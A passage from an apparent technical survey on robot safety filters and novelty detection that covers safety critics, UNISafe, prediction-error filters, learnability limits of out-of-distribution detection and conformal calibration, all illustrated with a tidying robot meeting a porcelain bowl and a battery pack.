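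Another approach makes the constraint depend less on the raw feature values. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that take as input the relation between the current features and those of fixed *anchor* examples. Suppose the robot stores a picture of a porcelain bowl and encodes it again after each update. A new bowl will match it both before and after the swap, since both sets of features change in the same way. But the method needs suitable anchors. If the only anchors are a glass and a cardboard box, the bowl and the acrylic block are equally far from each anchor, so the robot can't tell the bowl from the block.

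Finally, designers can give the filter its own encoder, trained on safety labels and kept fixed while the planner's encoder changes. This was the best of the three designs in Mootz and colleagues' maze experiment, which tested it with a fixed planner. It prevents drift without limiting the rest of the agent, but it requires training and running a second network. A filter that looks several steps ahead would also need a world model for the safety encoder's features. Because the safety encoder doesn't learn with the rest of the agent, it has to be updated separately before it can recognize a battery pack.

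### Carrying safety over to a new task

A frozen safety encoder or constraint helps only if what it learned in one setting holds in the next. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, made an early attempt to achieve this. Their agent first practices where accidents are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and learns a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the chance of future failure after each action:

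Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The next state and action are s′ and a′, E is the average over them, and γ discounts later failures. With γ = 0.9, a fall that is certain to happen three steps ahead counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. The agent then learns a harder task, and the critic removes any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

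Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in three simulations. An agent that had to reach a goal past two lava pits, with random disturbances to its movements, fell into a pit only 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had practiced walking at 0.3 meters per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4 meters per second, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. A robotic hand learned to turn a cube further than it had in practice. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the agent without the critic became better at the task.

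The new tasks were harder versions of the old ones, with the same kinds of failure. The safety proof explicitly assumes this similarity by requiring the practice data to cover the states and actions that occur later. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the critic's outputs outside that range to future work. The porcelain bowl and the battery pack would both fall outside it.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, that early penalties can make an agent too cautious. In a grid world with water hazards, one agent ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near its starting point. The proposed method trains a network on the agent's past runs under many different policies to estimate how many steps away the next unsafe state is. It then adds this estimate to the agent's input rather than blocking actions. For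 a state three steps from the water, for example, the estimate should peak at three.

Adding the estimate to a standard algorithm, constrained policy optimization, reduced the number of times a simulated hand dropped a pen during training from about 6,670 to 4,800 and improved its final performance. In a driving simulator, the same change raised the success rate from 9% to 47% and reduced the total penalty for collisions by about a quarter. Results varied a lot between the five training runs.

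Mani and colleagues then moved the estimator from a task in which the agent presses buttons in the right order to one in which it travels to a goal. With a frozen estimator, the agent learned faster and met its safety limit sooner than an agent without one. But an estimator trained from scratch on the new task led to better final performance than the frozen one, which they attribute to the different distribution of unsafe states in the two tasks. Transferring the estimator and continuing to train it worked best. The agent then matched the final performance it had with the estimator trained from scratch, and met the safety limit sooner.

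Even in familiar situations, the estimator misses some risks because it covers only a limited number of future steps. At the start of a long one-way track that leads to a hazard, its risk estimate is low even though the agent can no longer avoid the hazard.

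## Methods for detecting novelty, and how they have performed

A novelty detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. It can't just check whether a value occurred in training, because real features are continuous. Designers usually set the threshold from familiar examples, for instance so that 95% of them score below it. Whether a detector can flag the porcelain bowl or the battery pack depends on what its score compares.

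### Four kinds of score

The simplest detectors measure how far the current features are from those in the training data:

s(z) = min over training features z′ of ‖z − z′‖

The bowl's features, (0, 1), are a distance of 1 from those of both glass and cardboard, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the bowl but not the battery pack, which scores 0. A *density* detector instead fits a probability distribution p to the training features and scores features z by −log p(z), which is high for values that were rare in training. It can also flag the bowl but not the pack.

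A detector that measured the distance from the average of the training features would miss even the bowl, because all four possible feature values are equally far from that average, (0.5, 0.5). Deep SVDD avoids this by training another network, φ, that maps familiar examples as close as possible to a single point c. The score is ‖φ(z) − c‖. For the tidying robot, φ could be a − b, which gives 0 for glass and cardboard, −1 for the bowl and 1 for the acrylic block.

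*Reconstruction error* requires a decoder G, a network that turns features back into an image. Training makes it good at redrawing familiar scenes, and the score is the difference between the camera image o and the redrawn one:

s(o) = ‖o − G(E(o))‖²

The decoder never received (0, 1) in training, so it will probably draw the bowl badly. For the battery pack, it receives (0, 0) and draws a cardboard box. The real image may show a printed symbol or metal contacts that a box doesn't have, so this score, which uses the image as well as the features, could flag the pack. But the error is a sum over all pixels, and an 8-by-8-pixel symbol fills only 0.1% of a 256-by-256 image, so a patterned carpet could easily cause a larger error.

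*Ensemble disagreement* uses several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each predicts the next features from the current features and an action. Training makes their predictions agree where data are plentiful but not elsewhere, so they may disagree about what happens when the robot pushes something with the features (0, 1). But they all predict that the battery pack will slide like a box.

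The fourth score, *prediction error*, compares the features the world model predicted with those the encoder computes from the next observation:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

Here ẑ is the prediction and z is the encoder's output. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) traces the idea to 2006 work by Silva and colleagues, who used errors in predicted states and rewards to recognize that an agent's environment had changed. A world model with a decoder can supply both this score and reconstruction error. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023), an overview, relates the individual components of world models to earlier work on anomaly detection.

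| Score | What it compares | Porcelain bowl | Battery pack in plain view | Battery pack inside a cardboard box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or density | features with training features | flags it | misses it | misses it |
| Reconstruction error | image with redrawn image | probably flags it | flags it if it looks different enough from a box | misses it |
| Ensemble disagreement | several predictions for one action | probably flags it | misses it | misses it |
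| Prediction error | prediction with what happened | flags it after an unexpected result | flags it after an unexpected result | flags it after an unexpected result |

Prediction error is the only score that can reveal the hidden pack, because it alone uses new evidence from the robot's own actions. A box with a battery pack inside is heavy and may slide less far than the world model predicts. This works only if the encoder records position, and the tidying robot's two features don't include it. Even then, the evidence arrives only after the robot has acted.

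### UNISafe: treating uncertain predictions as failures

The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues relies on its world model's predictions even where the model has no data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this failing with a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in training. When the world model predicts a drive into that region, the predicted car suddenly jumps to a safe place, because the model has learned to produce scenes like the safe ones in its training data. The value function V learns from these predictions and rates the dangerous drive as safe.

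A detector that checks only the predicted features has the same problem, because the scene after the jump looks normal. Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, therefore scores the transition, meaning the current features together with the proposed action. They train a separate ensemble of five or ten networks on the world model's features. Each network k outputs a bell curve f_k over the next features, with a mean and a spread. The score is

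D(z, a) = H(average of all f_k) − average of all H(f_k)

where H measures how spread out a distribution is. Noise in the environment widens every individual prediction, so it raises both terms. Disagreement between the networks raises only the first term.

For two networks that predict a single number with the same spread σ and with means that differ by Δ, the formula reduces to

D = log( 2 / (1 + exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)) )

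If Δ = 2 and σ = 1, D is 0.38. If σ = 2, the same difference gives only 0.12, because both networks predict a noisy outcome. If the means are equal, D is zero no matter how noisy the outcome.

Seo and colleagues then add this uncertainty to the definition of failure. Let u be the score of the transition that led to features z, ε a threshold and κ a positive scaling factor. The new failure measure is

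ℓ̃(z, u) = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Suppose ℓ(z) = 0.6, u = 0.38, ε = 0.3 and κ = 1. The second term is −0.08, so the transition counts as a failure even though the predicted scene looks safe. The method sets ε by conformal calibration on familiar runs and computes V from ℓ̃ as before. Because V accounts for future steps, the filter can steer the agent away several steps before it reaches something unfamiliar, whereas a detector alone would only raise an alarm.

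The first test used a simulated car whose failure region did not appear in any of the 1,000 training runs. Seo and colleagues built versions of the same filter with different novelty scores and compared each version's outputs with the correct answers, which they could compute exactly because the car was simple.

| Score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states caught | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
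| Density of features | 99% | 56% | 64% |
| Density of features and action | 98% | 87% | 77% |
| Largest predicted noise | 78% | 88% | 79% |
| Ensemble disagreement, noise not separated | 88% | 97% | 94% |
| Ensemble divergence D | 93% | 95% | 97% |

Adding the action to the density score raised the share of unsafe states caught from 56% to 87%, which supports the argument for scoring transitions. The result also depended heavily on the threshold, ε. When ε was 0.3 higher, the filter caught only 43% of unsafe states.

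Another experiment measured how much of the benefit came from compensating for missing data. The car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training set contained 1,000 expert drives that stayed out of danger plus a varying number of random drives. Each filter's score was the average of its accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. Without random drives, the plain filter scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while UNISafe scored 0.84. With 50 random drives the scores were 0.84 and 0.93, and with 500 both filters reached 0.97. The uncertainty term therefore helped only when the data contained too few failures.

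In a harder simulation with camera images, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. The training data contained 3,000 safe and unsafe runs, and each filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
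| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, noise not separated from disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures and completed more tasks than the arm did without a filter. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished, because it also treated ordinary noise as a danger. In a variation with blocks of different sizes, weights and friction, the failure rate was 52% without a filter, 49% with the plain filter and 22% with UNISafe, which left 14% of those tasks unfinished.

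Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and put it on top. They trained on 720 runs, 90 of which were failures, then replayed the recorded commands from 50 runs that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and 8% with UNISafe, even though the plain filter had a stricter threshold. Recorded commands can't adapt to the filter's corrections, so this test can't show whether UNISafe lets the robot finish the task.

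These are strong results for one kind of novelty. In every test the objects and cameras were familiar, and the unseen failures were new places or movements within a familiar scene. Seo and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no new visual distractions appear. They also show a few examples with changed images. When they changed the target block's color, the score stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. After a drastic change to the scene, even the fallback action scored above the threshold, and the robot stopped. They give no error rates for these examples, so the examples don't show how often UNISafe would notice a porcelain bowl. It would certainly miss the battery pack, because D depends only on the features and the action.

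### Confident agreement on a wrong prediction

Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this limitation in *When World Models Lie* by changing how fast a simulated car moved. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone where the car traveled 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's score barely changed when the car entered the zone, and stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal also mapped the score over many positions and headings, and found no noticeable difference between the zone and its surroundings. All the networks in the ensemble had learned the old speed, so they made the same wrong prediction. Prediction error, in contrast, rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

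The tests also included ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold when its value estimates are inconsistent with each other. Its score stayed at zero for several steps after the car had entered the zone, because estimates learned from a wrong model can still be consistent.

Disagreement can also fall during a long prediction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model that UNISafe uses, in four simulated tasks where a body has to run, hop or balance a pole. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. From unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the level for familiar ones, while the gap between the body's predicted and true positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted back toward familiar regions of feature space, and the predicted rewards were higher than those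 the real actions earned.

UNISafe scores every predicted transition, so it can detect the first step into an unfamiliar situation. If it misses that step, the later ones may look normal. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone can't fix this, and that the world models themselves have to change.

### Using prediction error to adjust the filter

Cao and Bansal built a filter that becomes more cautious as its world model makes larger errors. It keeps a record of recent prediction errors and derives a radius q from them by adaptive conformal inference, a procedure that widens the radius after it proves too small and otherwise lets it shrink. The filter then looks for the worst value within that radius of the predicted features ẑ:

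V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

Suppose V is 0.4 at the predicted features, and its lowest value is 0.3 within a radius of 0.2 and −0.1 within a radius of 1. With a safety threshold of 0.15, the filter allows the action if recent errors have been small enough to keep the radius at 0.2, and blocks it if they have been large enough to widen the radius to 1. At the start of a run, the filter has little evidence, so it uses the largest permitted radius. In the slippery zone, larger errors widened the radius, and the filter steered the car away in time.

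Cao and Bansal next simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under familiar conditions, their filter had the fewest failures of those tested and about the same success rate as the others. They then disturbed the world model by doubling or halving the length of its time steps, or by feeding it camera images two or four steps old. Under these disturbances, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished, because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar until the robot stalled.

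Ensemble disagreement was too low for the car and too high for the arm, so an engineer could not have predicted from the car test that the same score would stall an arm. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm's more varied images, movements and contacts make disagreement more likely.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded commands through four filters, for 480 runs in total, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. Half of the recordings had originally ended in success and half in failure.

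- Under familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many failures.
- When the recording contained a sudden jerk of the dustpan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many, while the plain filter and ACoFi prevented few.
- When the camera images were ten steps old, or about two-thirds of a second, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, which was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second. The others took 17 to 18 milliseconds.

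Prediction error worked in these tests because something measurable went wrong before the harm. The slippery car moved farther than predicted for several steps before it reached the obstacle, and stale images produced errors throughout the run. The porcelain bowl, by contrast, stands on the floor just as the world model predicts, and the first unexpected observation may be the bowl breaking. A battery pack might bulge or smoke before it burns, but those signs would produce a prediction error only if the sensor and encoder registered them. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive.

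A robot could push gently first to get a warning. This could reveal that a cardboard box is unexpectedly heavy, but weight doesn't show whether the contents are fragile, since a heavy box may contain books. A gentle push also reveals little about whether porcelain would survive a hard one. Prediction error is therefore best suited to detecting new dynamics that appear early, and much less suited to detecting a new harm that follows normal-looking movement.

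### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested detectors on the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the right-hand wall. Whenever a detector flagged a problem, a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, chose the next action. The team tested each detector on 1,000 levels at many thresholds, so they could compare detectors that triggered the second agent equally often.

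Five of the scores measured how unsure the agent was about its next action, for example by the probability of its preferred action. The agent did better with each of the five than with no help, but it mostly asked for help after it had reached the wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, which was the actual novelty. An agent that has learned to run right with confidence has no reason to be unsure until it reaches the wall and gets no reward.

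Trinh and colleagues then used Deep SVDD, either on the raw image or on the agent's internal features. The version on raw images was barely better than the five uncertainty scores, perhaps because a coin fills so few pixels, while the version on features was clearly better. But neither version did better than asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, which roughly matched Deep SVDD and significantly outperformed the uncertainty scores. Deep SVDD's requests had no apparent connection to the coin's position, so its advantage over the uncertainty scores may have come simply from asking throughout the level and not only at the end.

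To see what a good detector could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where a wrong jump often misses the coin. Both systems did far better than the detectors. The team concludes that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all, since the agent never needed to recognize it in training.

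Asking for help at random is a useful benchmark, because a detector that can't beat it has shown no ability to recognize novelty. But random asking works better in CoinRun than it would in a house. If an agent has a 10% chance of asking at each step and 20 steps before a mistake becomes final, it has an 88% chance of getting help at least once. In a house, a single hard push can set fire to a battery pack, and a robot that asks 10% of the time would get help before only one in ten such pushes.

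*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the result holds beyond one game, comparing 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. It rated each method by its reward minus a penalty for asking for help. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Simple scores based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, whereas Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun study.

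To measure what was possible, Danesh and colleagues also trained systems with access to the test conditions. These did substantially better than the best practical method in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15, including the raw observation worked better than relying only on the agent's features or action probabilities, which fits the evidence that training discards details the agent didn't need. The scores measure task performance, not harm, so we can't tell from them which detector would best prevent rare accidents.

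A time limit is even simpler than random asking. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested one on a robot model in four tasks. The limit was 1.2 times the time by which three-quarters of successful training runs had finished, or 148 to 183 steps depending on the task. A plain timer triggers at the limit. A slightly more elaborate monitor triggers only if the robot has also almost stopped moving. In 400 new runs, this monitor detected all 208 failures and raised false alarms in 18% of the successful runs, ranging from 3% to 37% by task.

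Few detectors have such a low miss rate, but this one only recognizes robots that have got stuck. It could miss a robot that crushes a battery pack but finishes its work within the time limit.

### Changes that only experience reveals

Some novelties don't change how the environment looks. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested three of these in NovGrid's grid worlds: a door that needs a different key, deadly lava that becomes harmless, and harmless lava that becomes deadly.

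The WorldCloner system describes the world with rules that each contain a condition, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent stands at the locked door with the yellow key, the action "unlock" opens the lock. The conditions are ranges of values, such as the positions from which a step forward works. The system widens a range when it observes the same effect somewhere new, and splits it when the effect fails to occur. In a simple grid world, the rules predicted the next state almost perfectly after about 2,000 steps.

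WorldCloner reports a novelty if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if its prediction for the same state fails on more than two visits in a row. This method relies on prediction error, with the advantage that the failed rule shows what has changed. If a yellow key stops working, for example, the system can correct that one rule and practice with the corrected version. But outside a grid world, waiting for a second failure may be too dangerous. If lava has become deadly, the agent has to enter it to find out, and it can try again only because the game restarts.

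An agent can also miss a change because it never goes near it. When deadly lava became harmless, which opened a shorter route to the goal, WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react. DreamerV2, an agent that learns its behavior entirely from its world model's predictions, had still not found the new route after 2.5 million steps. Its world model kept predicting that the lava was deadly, so the agent kept avoiding it and never collected the evidence that would have corrected the prediction.

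The tidying robot has the same problem with the acrylic block. If a detector flags the block and the robot always leaves it alone, the robot never observes that pushing it is harmless. The false alarm then lasts until a person corrects it or the robot is allowed to push the block.

WorldCloner usually needed fewer steps than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent to recover its performance. With the new key, it needed 980,000 steps instead of 2.25 million, and with newly deadly lava, 1.07 million instead of 2.08 million. DreamerV2 needed 530,000 and 1.05 million, respectively. These figures are averages over three runs, which varied a lot. They count all the steps needed to relearn the task, which takes much longer than detecting the change.

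*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) removes the need to choose a threshold by hand. At each step, the world model estimates the current features twice, once from its memory and the new camera image, and once from its memory alone. The method tracks the gap between the two estimates. It needs no extra examples of novelty, but if the encoder encodes a battery pack as cardboard, the gap would not be unusual.

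Newer work gives the same kind of task to language models, which start with a lot of general knowledge. *EvoBelief* (2026) tested agents based on Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, in grid worlds. The agents did well where the world mostly worked as they expected and almost always failed where one hidden rule contradicted ordinary expectations. One agent unlocked a door on its fifteenth step and then spent the rest of the run trying to walk through it, although it could see that the door was still closed. Adding a fixed predictor didn't help, because the predictor relied on the same assumptions as the agent. UNISafe's ensemble failed in the slippery zone for a similar reason, since all its networks had learned from the same drives.

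*EvoBelief* proposes that an agent test its assumptions by experiment. In one run, 12 of the agent's 14 decisions were experiments, including picking up the key that worked, opening the door and closing it again. When a rule changed without notice partway through, the agent gained its largest advantage after adopting the new rule. Experiments like these are practical when the agent can close the door again or start a new run.

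## What a novelty detector can and cannot promise

Each detector in the previous section caught some kinds of novelty and missed others. Learning theorists have studied whether any method that learns only from familiar examples could do better. Statisticians instead take an existing detector and set its threshold so that one of its error rates stays below a known limit. Both approaches have produced guarantees, but these hold only under assumptions that a new object may violate.

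### Learning from familiar examples alone

The usual setting comes from Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. During training, the learner receives examples from one distribution, the familiar one. During use, a share α of the inputs comes from a second distribution, the new one, and the learner knows neither that distribution nor α. It has to produce a rule that accepts or flags each input. Leaving aside the sorting of familiar inputs into classes, the *risk* of a rule is

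R = (1 − α) · (false-alarm rate) + α · (miss rate)

If 10% of inputs are new, a rule that flags 5% of familiar inputs and misses 40% of new ones has a risk of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.085.

A *domain* is a familiar distribution paired with a new one. Detection is *learnable* for a set of domains if, as the training set grows, some method's expected risk approaches the lowest achievable risk at a rate that holds for every domain in the set.

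If the set includes every conceivable domain, detection is not learnable, because familiar and new inputs can overlap. Suppose every familiar object is cardboard and every new one is a battery pack, both with the features (0, 0). Accepting (0, 0) gives a risk of α, and flagging it gives 1 − α. The robot should therefore accept if α is below one half and flag if it is above, but it can't learn α from examples of cardboard, however many it sees.

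Fang and colleagues then assumed that no input could be both familiar and new. Detection still wasn't learnable for sets of rules with three common properties: each input has at least one rule that flags it as new, there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept, and the set has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning.

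For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The tidying robot's two features have four possible combinations, so with enough training data it could learn to flag every combination that never occurred, including the porcelain bowl's (0, 1). Real features are continuous, so this guarantee does not apply to them. Judging detectors by AUROC instead of risk leads to similar impossibility results.

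Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates why. When they restricted a distance-based detector to the 32 directions in feature space that best revealed one set of new images, it became significantly worse at detecting other new images, such as pictures of textures.

### A gap that the data do not show

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask whether detection becomes learnable when the learner can collect more examples. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, where one training-set size is enough for every domain, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the learner may collect as many examples as the particular domain requires. Detection remains unlearnable even in the non-uniform sense, with no limit on the kind of rule the learner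 may use and no overlap between familiar and new inputs.

An invented example illustrates the proof. Suppose the robot weighs things, and cardboard boxes are equally likely to have any weight between 0 and 1 kilogram. In a second world, every battery pack's weight falls within a particular one-milligram range, and no box's weight does.

1. The learner stops after some number of examples, say 1,000. In the first world, the chance that none of them falls within a given milligram is about 99.9%. The learner therefore almost always behaves the same way in both worlds.
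2. Suppose it promises an average risk of at most λ in every world. If it accepts the battery pack's weight, it misses every pack, which adds α to its risk. It can therefore accept that weight with a probability of at most about λ/α.
3. The gap could be anywhere, so the same limit applies to every weight. In the first world, which has no gap, the learner must then flag at least a share 1 − λ/α of ordinary boxes.
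4. Those false alarms alone give a risk of at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). This can't exceed λ, so λ must be at least α(1 − α).

If 10% of inputs are new, no learner is guaranteed a risk below 9% in all such worlds. A detector that never flags anything has a risk of 10%. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the gap can always be narrower.

### When detection is learnable

The proof depends on new inputs that lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones. If every new input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector that accepts anything within τ of a training example and flags the rest will flag every new input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the training set grows. This is the distance detector from the previous section, which flags the porcelain bowl with a threshold of 0.5.

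If the familiar inputs also lie in a region of known size, the learner can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. That number grows very quickly as features are added. For a region 1 unit across, τ = 0.5 and at most 5% false alarms with 95% confidence, Garov and Chaudhuri's formula gives about 4,100 examples for two features and about 60 trillion for ten. Their proof requires this many, but fewer may be enough in practice because real features often fill only a small part of the available space.

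A fixed gap isn't necessary if one of the two distributions is smooth. Garov and Chaudhuri require that its density f never changes abruptly:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ

C and γ are constants known in advance. The density of new inputs is zero where familiar inputs occur, so with C = 2 and γ = 1 it is at most 0.2 at a distance of 0.1 from them. Few new inputs are therefore close enough to pass as familiar. The same assumption about the familiar distribution also works, because the learner can limit what it accepts to regions where familiar examples are dense.

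Knowing the shape of the familiar region can also help. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that receive examples from only one side of a boundary, and notes that OOD detection is one such case. A natural strategy is to accept an input only if it lies in every region consistent with the examples. If the designers know that familiar objects fill a rectangle in size and weight, this strategy yields the smallest rectangle around the examples, which approaches the true one as examples accumulate. If they know only that a straight line separates familiar from new objects, it yields a polygon with ever more corners, and learning can fail.

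A more demanding version requires the learner to answer with one of the candidate regions. Ben-David and colleagues solved a long-open problem by finding the exact condition for this. The VC dimension must be finite, and there must be a limited number of candidate regions that all fit the examples but rarely all accept an input that the examples don't force them to accept.

These are worst-case results, and the researchers who proved them draw fairly hopeful conclusions. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that nobody chooses test data to defeat a particular detector, and suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data have convenient properties. They propose studying average risk instead, or letting the detector examine a whole batch of unlabeled inputs at once. Fang and colleagues find support for detection when new images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style.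 In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025), Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis prove that every class of rules with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable from one-sided examples if the learner also has samples from a suitable reference distribution. A reference distribution is suitable, roughly, if nothing common in the real data is extremely rare in it.

This reading is plausible for households, where objects such as porcelain aren't designed to confuse robots, and it gives good reason to expect detectors to flag many new objects. But a designer who wants a guarantee still has to know τ, the smoothness constants or a suitable reference distribution, and can't learn these from familiar examples alone.

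### Separation before and after the encoder

A detector that uses only features can recognize something new only if there is a gap between it and familiar things in feature space. The tidying robot's encoder places the battery pack and the cardboard box at distance 0 from each other, so no positive gap τ separates them.

In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), Smith, Huang and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is unavoidable somewhere. An encoder f preserves distances, up to constant factors L₁ and L₂, if

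L₁ · |x₁ − x₂| ≤ |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L₂ · |x₁ − x₂|

for every pair of inputs, with L₁ above zero. No encoder can do this if it outputs fewer numbers than it receives. For a smooth encoder, the reason is easy to see. At every image there are directions in which a small change leaves the features almost the same. A step of length 0.001 in such a direction changes them by only about a millionth, up to a constant. After 1,000 such steps in roughly the same direction, the image has moved by about 1, but the features have moved by only about 0.001.

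The theorem covers all possible images, including ones no camera would ever take, so an encoder might still keep real scenes apart. One remedy described earlier keeps feature distances within fixed bounds of input distances, and the theorem undermines the usual explanation of why it works. Smith and colleagues suggest instead that it works because, under certain conditions, the networks preserve differences that extend over large areas of an image, though fine detail can disappear when a network reduces the resolution. A detector would then be more likely to flag the bowl, whose whole outline is unlike a box, than a battery pack that differs by a small printed symbol.

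### Calibrating on familiar examples

*Conformal calibration* avoids most of these assumptions because it promises less. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to novelty detection. The designers set aside n familiar examples that played no part in training. For an input x with novelty score s(x), the detector computes

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out examples that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

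and flags x if p(x) is at most 5%. With 99 held-out scenes, it flags x if no more than four of them score as high as x does.

The premise is *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 99 held-out scenes and the next familiar scene is equally likely. The next scene is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it lands in the top five 5% of the time. This holds for any encoder or score. Seo and colleagues calibrated UNISafe on familiar runs in this way.

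The limit applies only to familiar inputs, so it bounds false alarms but not misses. A detector that ignored its input and flagged 5% of all things at random would meet the limit and still miss 95% of hazards. The distance detector does worse on the battery pack. The pack scores 0 and all 99 held-out scenes score at least that, so p is 1 and the detector accepts every battery pack, even though its false-alarm guarantee holds.

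With a better score, the detector would still have this problem, but with different inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a 2021 theorem by Zhang and colleagues that, unless a score practically identifies each input, some other distribution of inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar inputs do. A detector that uses only the score flags inputs from that other distribution as rarely as it flags familiar ones.

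Even the false-alarm limit is an average over all the calibration sets that the designers might have collected. With 99 scenes and a 5% target, about one set in ten gives a detector whose true false-alarm rate is above 8%, and the rate stays there until somebody recalibrates. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter limit that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 90%, for the set the designers actually have, but the resulting detector may flag fewer new things.

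### Calibrating on known hazards

Designers can limit misses by calibrating on hazards instead, as Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) do in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Suppose the designers have 19 recorded hazards, each with a danger score, and the robot stops whenever a score is at least as high as the lowest of the 19. If the next hazard is exchangeable with them, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The robot misses it only if it scores lower than all 19, so the miss rate is at most 1/20, or 5%. Mootz and colleagues require 49 hazards for a 2% limit by the same arithmetic.

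Luo and colleagues use a slightly different algorithm, which needs more than 19 hazards to limit the miss rate to 5%. They recommend about 30 to keep false alarms low, and in many of their driving and grasping tests the false-alarm rate was below 1%. A standard statistical bound needs about 600 hazards to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, even if the detector catches every one.

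The conformal guarantee needs so few examples because it covers each future hazard separately, so misses may still come in clusters. Luo and colleagues consider the guarantee acceptable for a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. The same concern applies to a company with thousands of tidying robots that share one threshold.

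When too few hazards have been recorded, keeping misses rare leads to many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if warnings depend on how a new score ranks among those of T recorded hazards, a miss rate of at most ε requires a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε. With nine recorded hazards and a 5% limit on misses, the robot must stop for at least half of all harmless things.

A new kind of hazard breaks the premise. If the 19 recorded hazards are all broken glasses, a battery pack doesn't come from the same source, so its 20 possible ranks need not be equally likely. Battery packs could rank last every time, in which case the robot would miss every one, and nobody could tell from the calibration data. Luo and colleagues note that collecting a new set is feasible because it can be small. For battery packs, though, somebody must already know about the danger and be able to stage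 or simulate about 19 fires.

### Adjusting the threshold after each error

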